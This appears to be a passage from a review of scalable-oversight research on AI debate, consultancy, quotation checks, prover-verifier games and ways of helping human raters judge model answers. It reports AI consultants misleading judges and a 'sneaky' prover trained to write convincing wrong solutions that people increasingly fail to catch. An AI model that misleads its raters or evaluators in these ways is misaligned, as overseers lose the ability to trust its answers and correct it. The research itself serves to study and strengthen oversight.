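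Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or human expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both methods in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The experts had read the story, but the judge could see only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. Most of the experts were student debaters from New York University.

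When human experts argued the cases, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The debates were also about a third shorter. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

Debate did not produce the same benefit with GPT-4. Judges were right 78% of the time when it debated and 80% when it acted as a consultant, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate could add little protection because GPT-4 was already bad at defending wrong answers as a consultant. It fooled judges in 13% of those consultancies, compared with 40% for human consultants.

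A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger debater. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and another copy of the model chose the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

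Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, using AI judges. The judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, because the added skill helped consultants most when they argued for wrong answers, but more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because it helped the side with the right answer more. If people respond in the same way, a developer could train models to win debates without teaching them to mislead. The researchers didn't train a model on the results, though. They made the arguments more persuasive by picking the best of several or by having the model revise one in response to criticism.

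The size of debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, which implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer. If the consultant were right nine times in ten, the same judges would be about 85% accurate, slightly better than after a debate, and a judge who always believed the consultant would be 90% accurate. But the same judges would still approve about 40 of every 100 wrong answers that the consultant defended, whereas judges chose the wrong answer after only about 16 of every 100 debates. Debate is therefore most attractive where a false approval does more harm than a false rejection.

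### Checking quotations automatically

Both debate experiments also used simple software to check quotations. When an expert quoted the story, the software marked the quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations as genuine. A similar tool would have left the invented quotations about open-access journals unverified, which might have made the rater who approved them hesitate.

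Khan and colleagues measured the tool's effect only with AI judges. Judges were less accurate when the experts could argue but not quote, because those defending a wrong answer could lie more easily. They were most accurate when the experts could only quote. The human fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind also did best with quotations and no reasoning.

Quotation checks stop an expert from inventing evidence but not from leaving it out. A consultant can quote three real sentences and omit a fourth that would settle the question. In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing sentence, so the two safeguards work well together. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on having a trusted text to quote from. A debate about whether a proof is valid or a business plan is wise would need another kind of evidence the judge could trust.

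### Where debate has not helped

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not make hurried judges more accurate. Google DeepMind also tested a short debate, as one of ten conditions. Raters saw two AI fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. Jain and colleagues think some raters may have ignored the two fact-checks, which contained twice as much text as any other kind of help.

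Jain and colleagues point out that debate has mostly helped when the debaters knew something the judge could not look up. The judges in the story experiments couldn't read the story, but the fact-checking raters could search the web. Many real raters fall between these two cases, because they could look up the answer if they had time.

In the experiment with law and Lojban questions, half of the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference was not significant. They were clearly more accurate than the rest when the chatbot's preferred answer was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern with AI judges, but those judges did worse with debate when the model was right.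 Recchia and colleagues detected no such loss among people.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) tested whether truth has the advantage that debate needs. In conversations where a model argued for a true or a false claim, the two were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of the answer. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident in the truth, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The models had no opponent to expose them, so the result doesn't refute the case for debate. But it does mean the opponent has to provide the protection, because an unsure judge can't be relied on to find the truth more convincing.

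*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a use of debate more relevant to training, in which a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers for reward. It compares debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone. As the title indicates, debate helped, but the paper measured the quality of the labels, not how well debate assists people. It also cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four kinds of oversight and found debate the most successful, although all four worked less well as the supervised model became more capable relative to its judge.

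Debate also takes more work than an ordinary rating, because the developer has to generate two sets of arguments and the judge has to read both. Judges can also stop too soon. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had decided after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring another round in such cases but did not test this.

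### Training models to write checkable answers

The procedures described so far help raters judge whatever the model writes. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to change how the model writes. They first rewarded a model only for solving school mathematics problems correctly. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

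The researchers then trained models in a kind of game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful role earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and the sneaky role earns it for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
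3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training for the next round.

Unlike a model in ordinary RLHF, the helpful prover is rewarded for being convincing only when it is also right. The verifier keeps training on the most misleading mistakes the prover can produce. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool.

Contractors also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, although no person had taken part in the training. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. They were less often correct than those of the model trained for correctness alone, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

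The same training also taught the prover to deceive people. Contractors became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model given different instructions, so a developer that released the helpful prover would also be releasing a model trained to write convincing mistakes.

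The method needs problems with known answers, because the developer must know which solutions to reward. Kirchner and colleagues tested it on one set of fairly easy mathematics problems. They hope that a model trained this way would also write checkable answers in subjects without an answer key, but they did not test this.

Later work has examined what a person can guarantee by checking an AI's claims. In mathematical analyses by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2026), an algorithm does the checking and occasionally asks a person for a judgment, which it treats as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this with its own approach, in which the person does the checking and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

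Some invented figures show why both matter. Suppose a properly done check passes a false claim 20% of the time, and the person does one check in ten wrongly. A false claim then passes a single check at most 28% of the time, and passes three checks at most about 2% of the time. But if any failed check leads to rejection, the person's mistakes could cause up to 27% of true claims to be rejected. The three-check figures assume that errors are independent, but a persuasive argument could easily mislead the same person three times.

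### More time and more raters

Giving hurried raters more time may not be enough to make them reliable. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers a base rate of $17.50 per question to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The freelancers' judgments were 74% accurate, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer, since GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

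Doing research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues consider confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes, as a possible explanation. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list didn't help, and those who received it were 73% accurate.

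The experiment did not compare 20 minutes with three, so it can't show that extra time is useless. Time probably helps most when the rater has the document that settles the question. Michael and colleagues used questions that most people had got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story, and that everyone had got right with unlimited time. Selecting questions for this contrast exaggerates the benefit of time, but the results still show that some mistakes are due to haste alone. When raters have to search for evidence on an unfamiliar subject, more time may mostly make them more confident.

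The evidence for using several raters is stronger. When Jain and colleagues showed people the search results and quotations, individuals judged 75.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, and majorities judged 84.5% correctly. Majorities of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters shared some mistakes, as expected when some sentences are harder than others.

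Voting works less well when everyone reads the same one-sided case. Khan and colleagues had an AI judge decide each question several times and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by about four percentage points after debates but slightly lowered it after consultancies. They did not report the same comparison for human judges in consultancies, but voting can't correct a mistake that most people make for the same reason. A developer could show each rater a different defence of the same answer, or show some raters none, so that one convincing argument can't sway them all, though none of these experiments tested that.

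Developers can also discard the verdicts that raters are least sure of. In the debates without questions from the judge, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. They covered 65% of the questions, so the developer would have to settle the rest in some other way.

### Shorter and plainer answers

A length limit gives a model less room to pile up claims, and both debate experiments used one. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, and Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words per argument. Both gave a lone consultant twice as much, so that judges would read similar amounts in each procedure. Khan and colleagues also limited length because their AI judge tended to favour longer arguments even when they were worse.

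Neither team varied the limit with human judges, so the experiments don't show whether shorter arguments mislead people less. The best evidence from people comes from the debates on British policy, in which AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to match their length and speed. But those participants were forming opinions, and the study didn't count false approvals. A tight limit could also do harm, since right answers sometimes need a long explanation. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, the debater defending the right answer had failed to present important evidence.

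In neutral rewriting, a second model would restate each answer plainly before the rater sees it, keeping the claims but removing the confident tone, flattery and decorative formatting. Kirchner and colleagues propose, but did not build, a similar system for mathematics, in which one model finds the solution and another turns it into a proof that people can follow. They suggest that this could avoid the legibility tax, because the first model would not have to write for a reader.

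When another model rewrites answers before ordinary rating, the original model can't earn reward for a style that raters never see. The developer would have to train the reward model on the rewritten answers and also rewrite every answer the reward model scores later, because otherwise the original style could still affect the reward. The rewriting model might also introduce errors or leave out an important qualification.

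Rewriting answers might also remove clues that raters need. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters could sometimes recognize a wrong answer because it contradicted itself, and a rewrite could inadvertently remove the contradiction. Raters can also use hesitant phrasing to identify which claims to check.
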